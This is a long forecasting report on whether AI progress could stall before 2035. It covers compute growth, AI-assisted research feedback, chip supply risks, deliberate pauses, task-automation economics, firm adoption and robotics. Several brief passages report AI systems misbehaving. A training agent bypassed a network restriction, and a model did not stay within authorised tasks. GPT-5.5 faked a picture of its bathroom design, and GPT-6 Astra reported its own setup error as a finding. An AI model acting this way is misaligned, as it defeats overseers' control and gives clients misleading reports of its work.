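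Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones hardly move. AI might then solve famous problems in mathematics and make discoveries in computational chemistry, but have little effect on less orderly work.

The weak point is the assumption that skills do not carry over. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research that call for judgment. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. This is the company's own measure, and METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluation designs from models suggests that skills do not carry over. A narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn from very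 few examples, or to go on learning after its release, and broad abilities could then catch up quickly.

An uneven outcome like this may be one of the more likely ways to reach an ordinary economy in 2035, because it would leave people with a lot of work that AI does poorly. It would not be a capability stall, though, since the time horizon in software would keep growing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

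The main objection to every route so far is that AI could find ways around the shortage. Better algorithms make better AI, which then finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Three numbers decide the answer:

r × e × s > 1

- r is the return on research. It is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
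- s is the response of AI's ability to better algorithms. It is about 6.5 when the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures ability, so a tripling of efficiency is worth about 7 points.
- e is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index.

To pass the threshold, each point must make research at least 15 percent more productive, since 6.5 times 0.15 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

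The true figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because research takes chips as well as people's time.

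But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity doubled over the last four points alone, the recent gain would be 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The companies have not released the data needed to check this, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The loop amplifies improvements even below the threshold. At 9 percent a point, its strength is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original improvement. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which fits a loop of roughly this strength.

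However, if the feedback loop from AI-assisted research has constant strength, it can only multiply the progress that other inputs provide. If the growth of chips and staff halves, total progress also halves in the long run. AI-assisted research can fully offset a compute slowdown only if the loop gets stronger as chips get scarcer.

AI may be speeding up AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither number measures progress directly, since a company can run more agents and accept more code without learning much. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold.

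Scarce chips could also weaken the loop, because many of the best new algorithms work only at large scale. In the extreme case, ability follows min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and ability levels off until more chips arrive. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found large-scale algorithms because they had growing amounts of compute. With fewer chips, they would look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, as university laboratories already do.

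AI-assisted research is therefore a good reason to doubt that a compute slowdown would be as damaging as the 2025 model implies, but it does not yet justify thinking that compute no longer matters.

### A loss of money or chips

AI companies pay for much of their research with investors' money, so a loss of investor confidence could slow progress before any technical limit does. If investors decided that the returns would not come, budgets would fall, and developers would run fewer experiments and smaller training runs.

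Several things would limit the damage. Existing data centres would keep running, and bankrupt owners would probably sell them cheaply. Revenue from customers would continue. Chips would also keep improving. A LessWrong contributor estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, so compute could grow considerably even on a flat budget.

A war or a trade embargo could do more harm, because a lost factory can't be replaced quickly, even with plenty of money. Only a few factories in the world make advanced AI chips, and the most important belong to TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build. If a conflict closed the Taiwanese factories in 2030, replacements started at once might open in 2034 or 2035. They would need manufacturing equipment that comes largely from one Dutch company, ASML, and normally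 takes 12 to 18 months to deliver.

Developers would still have the chips they owned when the war began and could take more of the world's supply from other users. Algorithms would improve for a time, but with fixed compute for experiments, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. A long closure is one of the few single events that could plausibly keep AI progress slow for most of the early 2030s.

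Local politics is a milder threat. Opposition from residents led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Developers can often build somewhere else, so this opposition looks more likely to cause delays than a stall.

### Deliberate slowdowns

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down briefly in 2026. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

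The next incident came in September, when an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and, the Associated Press reported, would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks during internal tests.

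A two-week pause barely affects the trend. If the horizon doubles every four months, the pause makes it about 8 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been. A company that stopped for a year would lose far more, but its rivals would have a strong reason to carry on. Voluntary pauses can therefore cause a stall only if nearly all the leading developers join and stay in.

Governments could enforce a longer stall. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for slowing the approach to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. *AI 2040* stresses that its "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but action by the United States and China delays it to 2040.

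Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a blogger who contributed to the text, describes how the agreement would work. The two countries would take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and data centres' electricity use. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. From the early 2030s, both governments would raise a shared limit on AI's capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people. AI systems would then spend years working out how to make stronger ones safe.

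Plan A would slow AI progress only in comparison with an even faster alternative. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy would roughly double every year under the plan, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The United States would fail the test for an ordinary economy on both growth and wages, so the plan could succeed completely without producing the 2035 that this report examines.

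The agreement might also break down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software from about 2030 while the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement failed in 2033, AI could improve itself about 25 times as fast as it would have without the pause, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. Plan A tries to prevent this by letting each country destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would do so, because it would lose its own data centres in return, which would wreck much of its economy.

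This objection matters for any pause that restricts software but not chips. Computing power could keep growing during the pause, so AI may advance suddenly when it ends.

A pause that also restricted chips would be more likely to keep 2035 ordinary. *AI 2040* includes a stricter option, Plan S, which would halt AI progress completely and lastingly. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the planners expect such a halt to collapse within years or decades, and they worry that it would give secret projects more time to succeed. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and thinks they could delay progress by 15 to 30 years. That would be long enough, but governments would have to limit one of the world's most profitable industries before they had proof that it was dangerous.

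### Delay, or a stall that lasts until 2035

The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough way to tell delays from stalls. The table assumes that compute now grows 3.5-fold a year and shows how the horizon's doubling time would change if that growth slowed, starting from either the recent or the older pace of progress.

| Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time, from four months now | Doubling time, from seven months now |
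|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (no change) | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1.55-fold (funding stops rising; chip output still expands) | 11 months | 20 months |
| 1.4-fold (flat budgets, better chips) | 15 months | 26 months |
| 1.2-fold | 27 months | 48 months |
| 1.1-fold | 53 months | 92 months |

A stall means a doubling time of at least 36 months. To cause one, compute growth would have to fall to somewhere between 15 and 28 percent a year, and flat budgets would not be enough. The usual limits on chips, power, building time and money are therefore more likely to slow progress than to stall it. The rule linking compute growth to doubling time may be too optimistic, because the returns on compute could level off, or too pessimistic, because it leaves out the work of AI researchers.

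A long closure of the main chip factories could hold AI progress down until 2035, as could a lasting treaty that limited both chips and software. Training methods could also reach a limit that more compute does not overcome, with no replacement ready for years. None of these is impossible, but the first two would require a major political event, and measurements of software ability do not yet show the third.

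A combination of milder problems is perhaps easier to imagine. For example, investors might lose patience in 2029, just as longer tasks become harder to train on and AI researchers run out of easy improvements while they wait for chips. Each problem alone would delay progress by a year or two, but together they could delay it much longer, because weak results would discourage the investment that might have fixed the problems.

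## What language models automate, and how fast firms take it up

Firms would keep the AI systems they had when a stall began, whatever caused it. How much those systems changed work would depend largely on how often they failed and how much it cost to catch the failures.

### A job of ten tasks

Most jobs combine many tasks, and AI rarely does all of them well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do a step of work. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI produces the work and a person checks it. In an automated step, AI produces the work and passes it on unchecked.

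Take a property manager who works 40 hours a week on ten tasks of four hours each. A language model does six of them well. It sorts tenants' messages, drafts replies, asks for repair quotes, compares the quotes, keeps the accounts and writes the owners' monthly report. The manager still inspects flats, settles disputes, negotiates with contractors and approves spending.

For each of the six tasks, she spends 15 minutes giving instructions and 45 minutes checking the result. Suppose the result is good enough four times out of five, and she redoes the rest by hand. Her average time for one task is then:

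instructions + checking + chance of failure × time by hand = 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours

The six tasks take her 10.8 hours instead of 24, and the whole job takes 26.8 hours instead of 40. AI does 60 percent of her tasks but saves only 33 percent of her time. The saving depends heavily on the success rate:

| Chance that AI does a task properly | Hours for the six tasks | Hours for the whole job | Output per hour, compared with no AI |
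|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 34 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 10.8 | 26.8 | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 7.2 | 23.2 | 1.7 times |
| 100%, but she still checks | 6 | 22 | 1.8 times |
| 100%, with no instructions or checks | 0 | 16 | 2.5 times |

Even free and perfect AI can't get the job below 16 hours, because four tasks remain hers.

Some work is much harder to check. If checking took three hours, as it might for an unfamiliar contract, AI would have to succeed 81 percent of the time to break even. The example is too pessimistic about AI because she could often repair a bad draft instead of starting again, but too optimistic because she would miss some errors.

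The manager could use the 13 hours she saves to look after more buildings. But if her firm had 30 managers and no new buildings, it would need only about 20 of them.

### Chains of steps and the cost of errors

She could save more time by letting AI ask for the quotes, compare them and enter the best one in the accounts before she checked anything. Demirer, Horton and colleagues call such a sequence of steps a chain. Because a person checks only the final output, a longer chain takes no more checking than a short one. But an error at any step can spoil the result.

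Suppose she chains three tasks together, giving one set of instructions and checking only the final result, and redoes all three by hand if it is wrong. At a success rate of 80 percent per task, the chain works only 51 percent of the time. It takes her 6.9 hours on average, while checking each task separately takes 5.4. At 95 percent, the chain takes 2.7 hours and separate checks take 3.6. The chain becomes faster at a success rate of about 90 percent.

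AI could therefore improve for years without changing how a firm works, and then a small improvement could lead the firm to reorganise a whole process. AI may also take over a step that a person does better, because pausing the process for that person costs the firm more than AI's occasional mistakes.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested the idea by matching records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to lists of the tasks in each occupation. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would be expected by chance. It did a smaller share of the work when the steps that suited it were scattered through a process, even when the number of suitable steps was the same. The task lists were unordered, so the researchers used a language model to order them, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order.

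Longer chains need very reliable steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n:

| Steps in the chain | 99% success per step | 95% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

Real agents do somewhat better than this because they notice and fix some of their own mistakes.

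Time horizons depend on the required success rate in a similar way. In METR's formula, k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a value used here only for illustration, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. A system with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would then succeed 80 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks, 95 percent on tasks of about two hours, and 99 percent on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 40-hour figure is useful to a firm that can test the output automatically, but one that cannot tolerate mistakes may have to plan around the 24-minute figure.

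### The O-ring argument

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, one bad step can ruin the whole product, however good the other steps are. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure led the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the idea to single jobs, where one badly done task can ruin the value of the rest.

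The simplest version multiplies the quality of each task:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

If all ten tasks have a quality of 0.95, the product has a quality of 0.60. If AI raises six of them to 0.99, the product rises to 0.77. Any improvement in the four remaining tasks is then worth 28 percent more, because it is multiplied by the higher quality of the other six. The worker also has more time for those four tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show that a worker's income can rise for these reasons while machines take over part of the job. They conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up its tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

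The protection disappears when AI can do the last of the person's tasks. Automation may raise a worker's pay while it covers nine of a job's ten tasks, then end the job when it covers the tenth. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together before it gains anything, so steady improvements in AI can lead firms to automate with little warning.

A job can also lose its protection even if people still do part of it. Customers may accept a worse product if it is much cheaper, as a landlord might accept a dull monthly report at a tenth of the price. The remaining work may also need fewer people or less skill. The property manager's four tasks take 16 hours, so one person could do them for two and a half of the old jobs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues point out that if the remaining work is mostly simple checking, the firm may hire someone at lower pay.

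The argument is therefore more useful for explaining why some human work remains than for predicting how many people will do it. It would be stronger if AI progress stalled, because AI would not get better at the tasks that still needed a person.

### What happened when programmers used AI

Software is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI quickly and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of accepted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. The company paid for AI tools without a limit, so the results are closer to a best case than to an average.

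The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using co-workers whose AI use did not change as a control. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026.

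The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The basic method gives an average gain of 42 percent over all the months after adoption. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted give 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent is not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

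The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers do not seem to have inflated the count by splitting up their work. But reviewers struggled to keep up, as pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is somewhat reassuring, but slow damage to the code might not show up for years.

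Checking may take even more work at other companies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people needed 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks work from the first line of code to the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

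Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the difference with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI produces twice as much and human effort stays the same, final output rises by 21 percent. Even if AI produces an infinite amount, final output rises by only 26 percent.

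The number of new apps has also grown, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase in four large app marketplaces. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, and a count of releases does not include improvements within each release. The benefit may therefore be larger than 30 percent.

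An earlier METR trial found that experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI. When METR (2026) tried to update its measurements, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR considers the new data unreliable but thinks AI now speeds developers up more than it did in 2025. The refusals suggest that developers find AI useful, although people can overestimate how much a tool helps them.

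### Tests on whole projects

AI does much worse when it has to deliver a finished project that a client would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects, such as making an animated advertisement or redesigning a bathroom. A project counts as automated if human judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The 240 projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200 (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

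The best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains why time horizons don't work for this kind of job. Agents did not fail more often on projects that took people longer. They could finish some long design and coding jobs in minutes but failed at some that people do quickly, such as writing down music by ear. METR's 40-hour horizon is therefore of little use to an advertising agency.

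Checking the projects is also hard to automate. An AI judge that matched human judges on older AI models approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge had to open the 3D model in design software to notice that the picture was fake.

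In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work done by Epoch AI's employees and graded it by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would still have needed revision or a fresh start. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

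These tests leave out some of the hardest parts of a job. The freelance projects, for example, include no direct contact with clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in such tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could replace a whole profession. But the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent took less than a year, and many of the weaknesses agents had in 2025 may have been temporary.

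AI may also create new work for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies profit from AI-related work, and some freelancers could still have less work even if others get larger projects.

### How many firms use AI

Most American firms still do not use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent used it from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it six months later. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, puts the share at 18 percent unweighted and 32 percent weighted.

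Surveys of workers give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably use it even though their employer has not adopted it.

Adoption rates from before and after November 2025 are hard to compare because the Census Bureau changed its survey question that month. It had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks whether they use it in any business function, which includes office work such as marketing. Firms seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. Their plans at the beginning of 2025 matched the adoption rate at the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

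If adoption rose by four percentage points a year from 18 percent at the end of 2025, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2033. At eight points a year, roughly the pace firms' plans implied, half would use it by the end of 2029. We can infer little from either date about how deeply firms would use AI, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks.

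### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known argument for slow diffusion. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. A laboratory can train a better model in months, but before a hospital adopts a product, it has to show that the product is safe, decide who is liable for errors and retrain its staff. An AI system that can do a task may still fail too often for anyone to rely on it.

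Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Early factory owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little, because they kept the old layout of shafts and belts. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. That took decades, partly because they had to replace buildings and learn new ways to manage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too. They think people will still have work, but more of it will be directing and supervising AI.

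Software can spread faster than electric motors because firms already have computers and internet connections, so they can start using a new model on the day of its release. Coding agents emerged in the first half of 2025. By February 2026, according to *Agentic much* (2026), between 22 and 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent in roughly a year.

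But programmers are unusually well placed to take up these tools, because they can adopt one on their own, test its output automatically and undo most mistakes. A hospital or a bank can do much less of this. Fast adoption also doesn't guarantee a fast benefit. Even with unlimited tools, the company took ten months to approach its target, and machines took over much of the checking.

A stronger reply is that AI, unlike the electric motor, can help with its own adoption. An agent can read the manual for an old computer system, write the code that connects it to a new one and move the records across, which would remove much of the technical work. But some evidence so far suggests that agents help least in the old systems that established firms most need to change. A study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, compared with 12 percent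 in older ones, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. And agents can't grant a firm regulatory approval or persuade two departments to merge.

Other critics accept that AI's early effects may be gradual but deny that this makes it a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a slow start does not show that AI will keep resembling past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what work would be left for people once machines could replace their brains, even if the change took decades. Both objections depend on AI continuing to improve. If it stalled below the human level, the comparison with electricity would be much more convincing.

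AI will probably spread through programming and similar work in years rather than decades. In medicine, law and government, this could easily take until 2035 or later, because mistakes can harm people and the rules change slowly.

### If models froze in late 2026

If no model ever became more capable than those of December 2026, firms would still have nine years to make better use of them.

The models would get cheaper to run, even without more efficient software. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, it would buy about 20 times as much by the end of 2035. The Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each freelance project. If it spent the full amount every time and succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, each success would cost about $950, while clients paid people a median of $200. At a twentieth of the price, each success would cost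 less than $50. Lower prices would also make it worthwhile to use AI on small jobs that nobody does now, such as checking every old invoice for errors.

Cheaper computing could also make AI more reliable, but only on tasks where the results are easy to check. If one attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 97 percent of the time. A programmer can run automatic tests on all five and keep one that passes. A client who wants a bathroom design has to look at all five, and the AI judges that could help still rate work far too highly.

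Better tools would help with this. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did better work when a second agent reviewed it like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. Firms could also connect models to company records and write down procedures that employees now follow from memory. A freeze might encourage this kind of investment, because a company that builds a way around a model's weakness today risks the next model making it unnecessary.

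Reorganising work could matter more than either. Demirer, Horton and colleagues distinguish the short run, when a firm fits AI into existing jobs, from the long run, when it also redesigns the jobs. They mention a recent experiment in which start-ups had the same tools and training, but some founders learned more about reorganising around AI. The results fit the older finding that computers raise productivity mainly when firms change how they work.

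Results from the company with the doubling target seem to support this, because its developers gained more the longer they used AI. But AI models also improved during those months. He and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of longer use from the effect of better models and could not. When they added a made-up model release, dated August 2025, to their calculations, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. So nobody knows how much developers would have gained if the models had not improved.

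New firms could move faster than old ones because they have no old software to connect or existing jobs to redesign. A new property company could design every process for AI from the start and employ people mainly for inspections and disputes. But more new firms would not necessarily produce more useful output. More new products are already appearing in the app marketplaces, but use of them has not increased.

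The property manager's job gives a rough idea of the combined effect. Suppose that by 2035 better tools have raised the success rate on her six tasks from 80 to 95 percent and cut the time she spends on instructions and checking from an hour to half an hour per task. Each task would then take her 0.7 hours, and the whole job about 20 hours. She would get twice as much done per hour as without AI, compared with 1.5 times in 2026. This would be a large second gain from the same models, but there would be little room for more, because 16 of the 20 hours would go to tasks that the models cannot do.

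By 2035, AI would probably write most code, and a few programmers would decide what to build and check the results. Standard reports, basic charts, simple images and first drafts would rarely need much human time. In firms that had reorganised, AI would also handle long series of routine paperwork tasks with a single check at the end.

People would keep most work whose quality is hard to check, such as planning research or deciding which product to sell, and much of the work that depends on trust between people or on facts that nobody has written down. Somebody would still have to answer for medical decisions and company accounts, although one person might answer for far more of them than today. Automating most physical work would depend on robots instead of language models.

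This forecast is most likely to be wrong about checking. The AI judge of freelance projects ranked the models almost correctly, even though it approved too many of their projects. The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors mainly to the judge's trouble operating professional software. Engineers might fix some of that by connecting the judge to the software better, without a more capable model. If they did, AI could take over much more design and office work during a freeze than its 2026 scores suggest.

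## Robots in 2035 if progress is slow

Robots face limits that barely affect a chatbot. They could lag far behind software, or go on improving after software stalls.

### Why physical work is a separate question

Developers trained language models on text that people had already written. Nobody has a comparable record of how hands move and what they feel, so robot developers have to make one, often by steering a robot through the same task again and again. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70 percent of the time. On a messier version, it succeeded 40 percent of the time after 3,000 demonstrations. These figures come from *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI of what robots can do without human control (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

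Testing robots is slow too. A language model can take a thousand exams overnight, but a real-world robot test needs hardware and a person to reset the task between attempts, for example by unlacing a shoe. Simulation helps, though *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that it isn't cheap at large scale either.

Robots have little margin for error when they handle objects. They can be 10 centimetres off when they cross a room, but not when they reach for a glass. They also have to be safe when they fail. A walking robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it lands with 16 times the energy. Many warehouses avoid this danger by keeping people away from the machines, but a family cannot do that in its kitchen.

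Battery life is another limit. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. Prices range from $13,500 for a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree to $130,000 for a humanoid from the American company Figure.

A company can copy a finished language model in minutes, but every robot needs its own motors, sensors and hands. According to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, Elon Musk has said that nearly all the parts of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, are new and have no supply chain yet. Chinese factories have moved faster. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that PrimeBOT, which sells personal robots for about $3,000, finished its 5,000th on 25 October 2026 and announced its 10,000th two weeks later. Companies can clearly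 make cheap robots in large numbers, but it is harder to make them useful.

Better language models help robots only up to a point. Anthropic had language models supervise a robot model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The best language models often detected when a movement was about to fail, and they helped with tasks the robot model could not do alone. But the robot model still did better without supervision on tasks it could already do.

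### Five kinds of machine

Forecasts about robots often mix up machines that have little in common. A welding arm repeats one programmed movement for years, while a humanoid is supposed to do whatever a person could do in the same place. The term "home robot" covers both existing robot vacuum cleaners and hypothetical robot housekeepers.

The numbers for most kinds of robot come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* covers industrial robots, and its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* covers the other kinds except robotaxis. The size of Waymo's robotaxi fleet comes from Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. The humanoid count for 2026 comes from Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which cites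 the firm Counterpoint Research.

| Machine | What it does | Latest worldwide numbers, unless noted |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot, usually a fixed arm | Repeats a programmed movement, such as a weld | 5 million in use; over 600,000 installed in 2025, almost 38,500 of them in the United States |
| Warehouse robot | Carries goods, or picks them up and puts them down | 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, including some that work outside warehouses |
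| Robotaxi | Drives paying passengers with nobody at the wheel | About 4,000 Waymo cars in 15 US cities in October 2026 |
| Humanoid | Works in places built for people | About 7,000 full-size professional models sold in 2025; over 38,000 of all kinds shipped in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Home robot | Mostly cleans floors or mows lawns | 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025 |

IFR's service-robot figures cover 238 suppliers and not the whole industry, so they are probably too low.

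Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports one firm's count of 19,100 and Counterpoint's count of over 22,000. The research firm IDC found nearly 25,000, according to *IDC* (Gasgoo, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. IFR's count of 7,000, for example, includes only machines taller than 140 centimetres, which excludes Unitree's popular G1, at about 130. Counterpoint and IDC agree that shipments were four to five times as high as a year earlier.

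Few of these humanoids do the work of a labourer. IFR's secretary general says that research institutions and companies seeking data to train AI models bought many of the 7,000. Carmakers were testing a handful or a few dozen per plant, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. In the third quarter of 2026, the growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public transport, where robots can do jobs that require no heavy lifting, such as greeting visitors. The Chinese company AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

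### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot at each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape. Robots that only have to move around are already used commercially, for example to inspect undersea pipes or haul ore in remote mines. Robots that handle objects do well in a few orderly places and poorly elsewhere.

| Task | Success | Speed compared with a person | Conditions |
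|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed goods in a warehouse | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | About the same | Fixed arm in an area without people; a person helps when it gets stuck |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% | 60% | Uniform items; one 24-hour run |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | About 95% | 25% | One-hour demonstration |
| Folding clothes | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for jeans | 10% or less for jeans | Shirts already buttoned |
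| Plugging in rigid connectors | 100% | 27 seconds each | Four types of connector, all easy to reach |
| A set of difficult chores, such as unlocking a door | About 52% on average | 20% for the key | Under nine hours of training data for most chores |
| Assembling unfamiliar furniture | Not achieved | – | A robot holds the planks while a person drives the screws |

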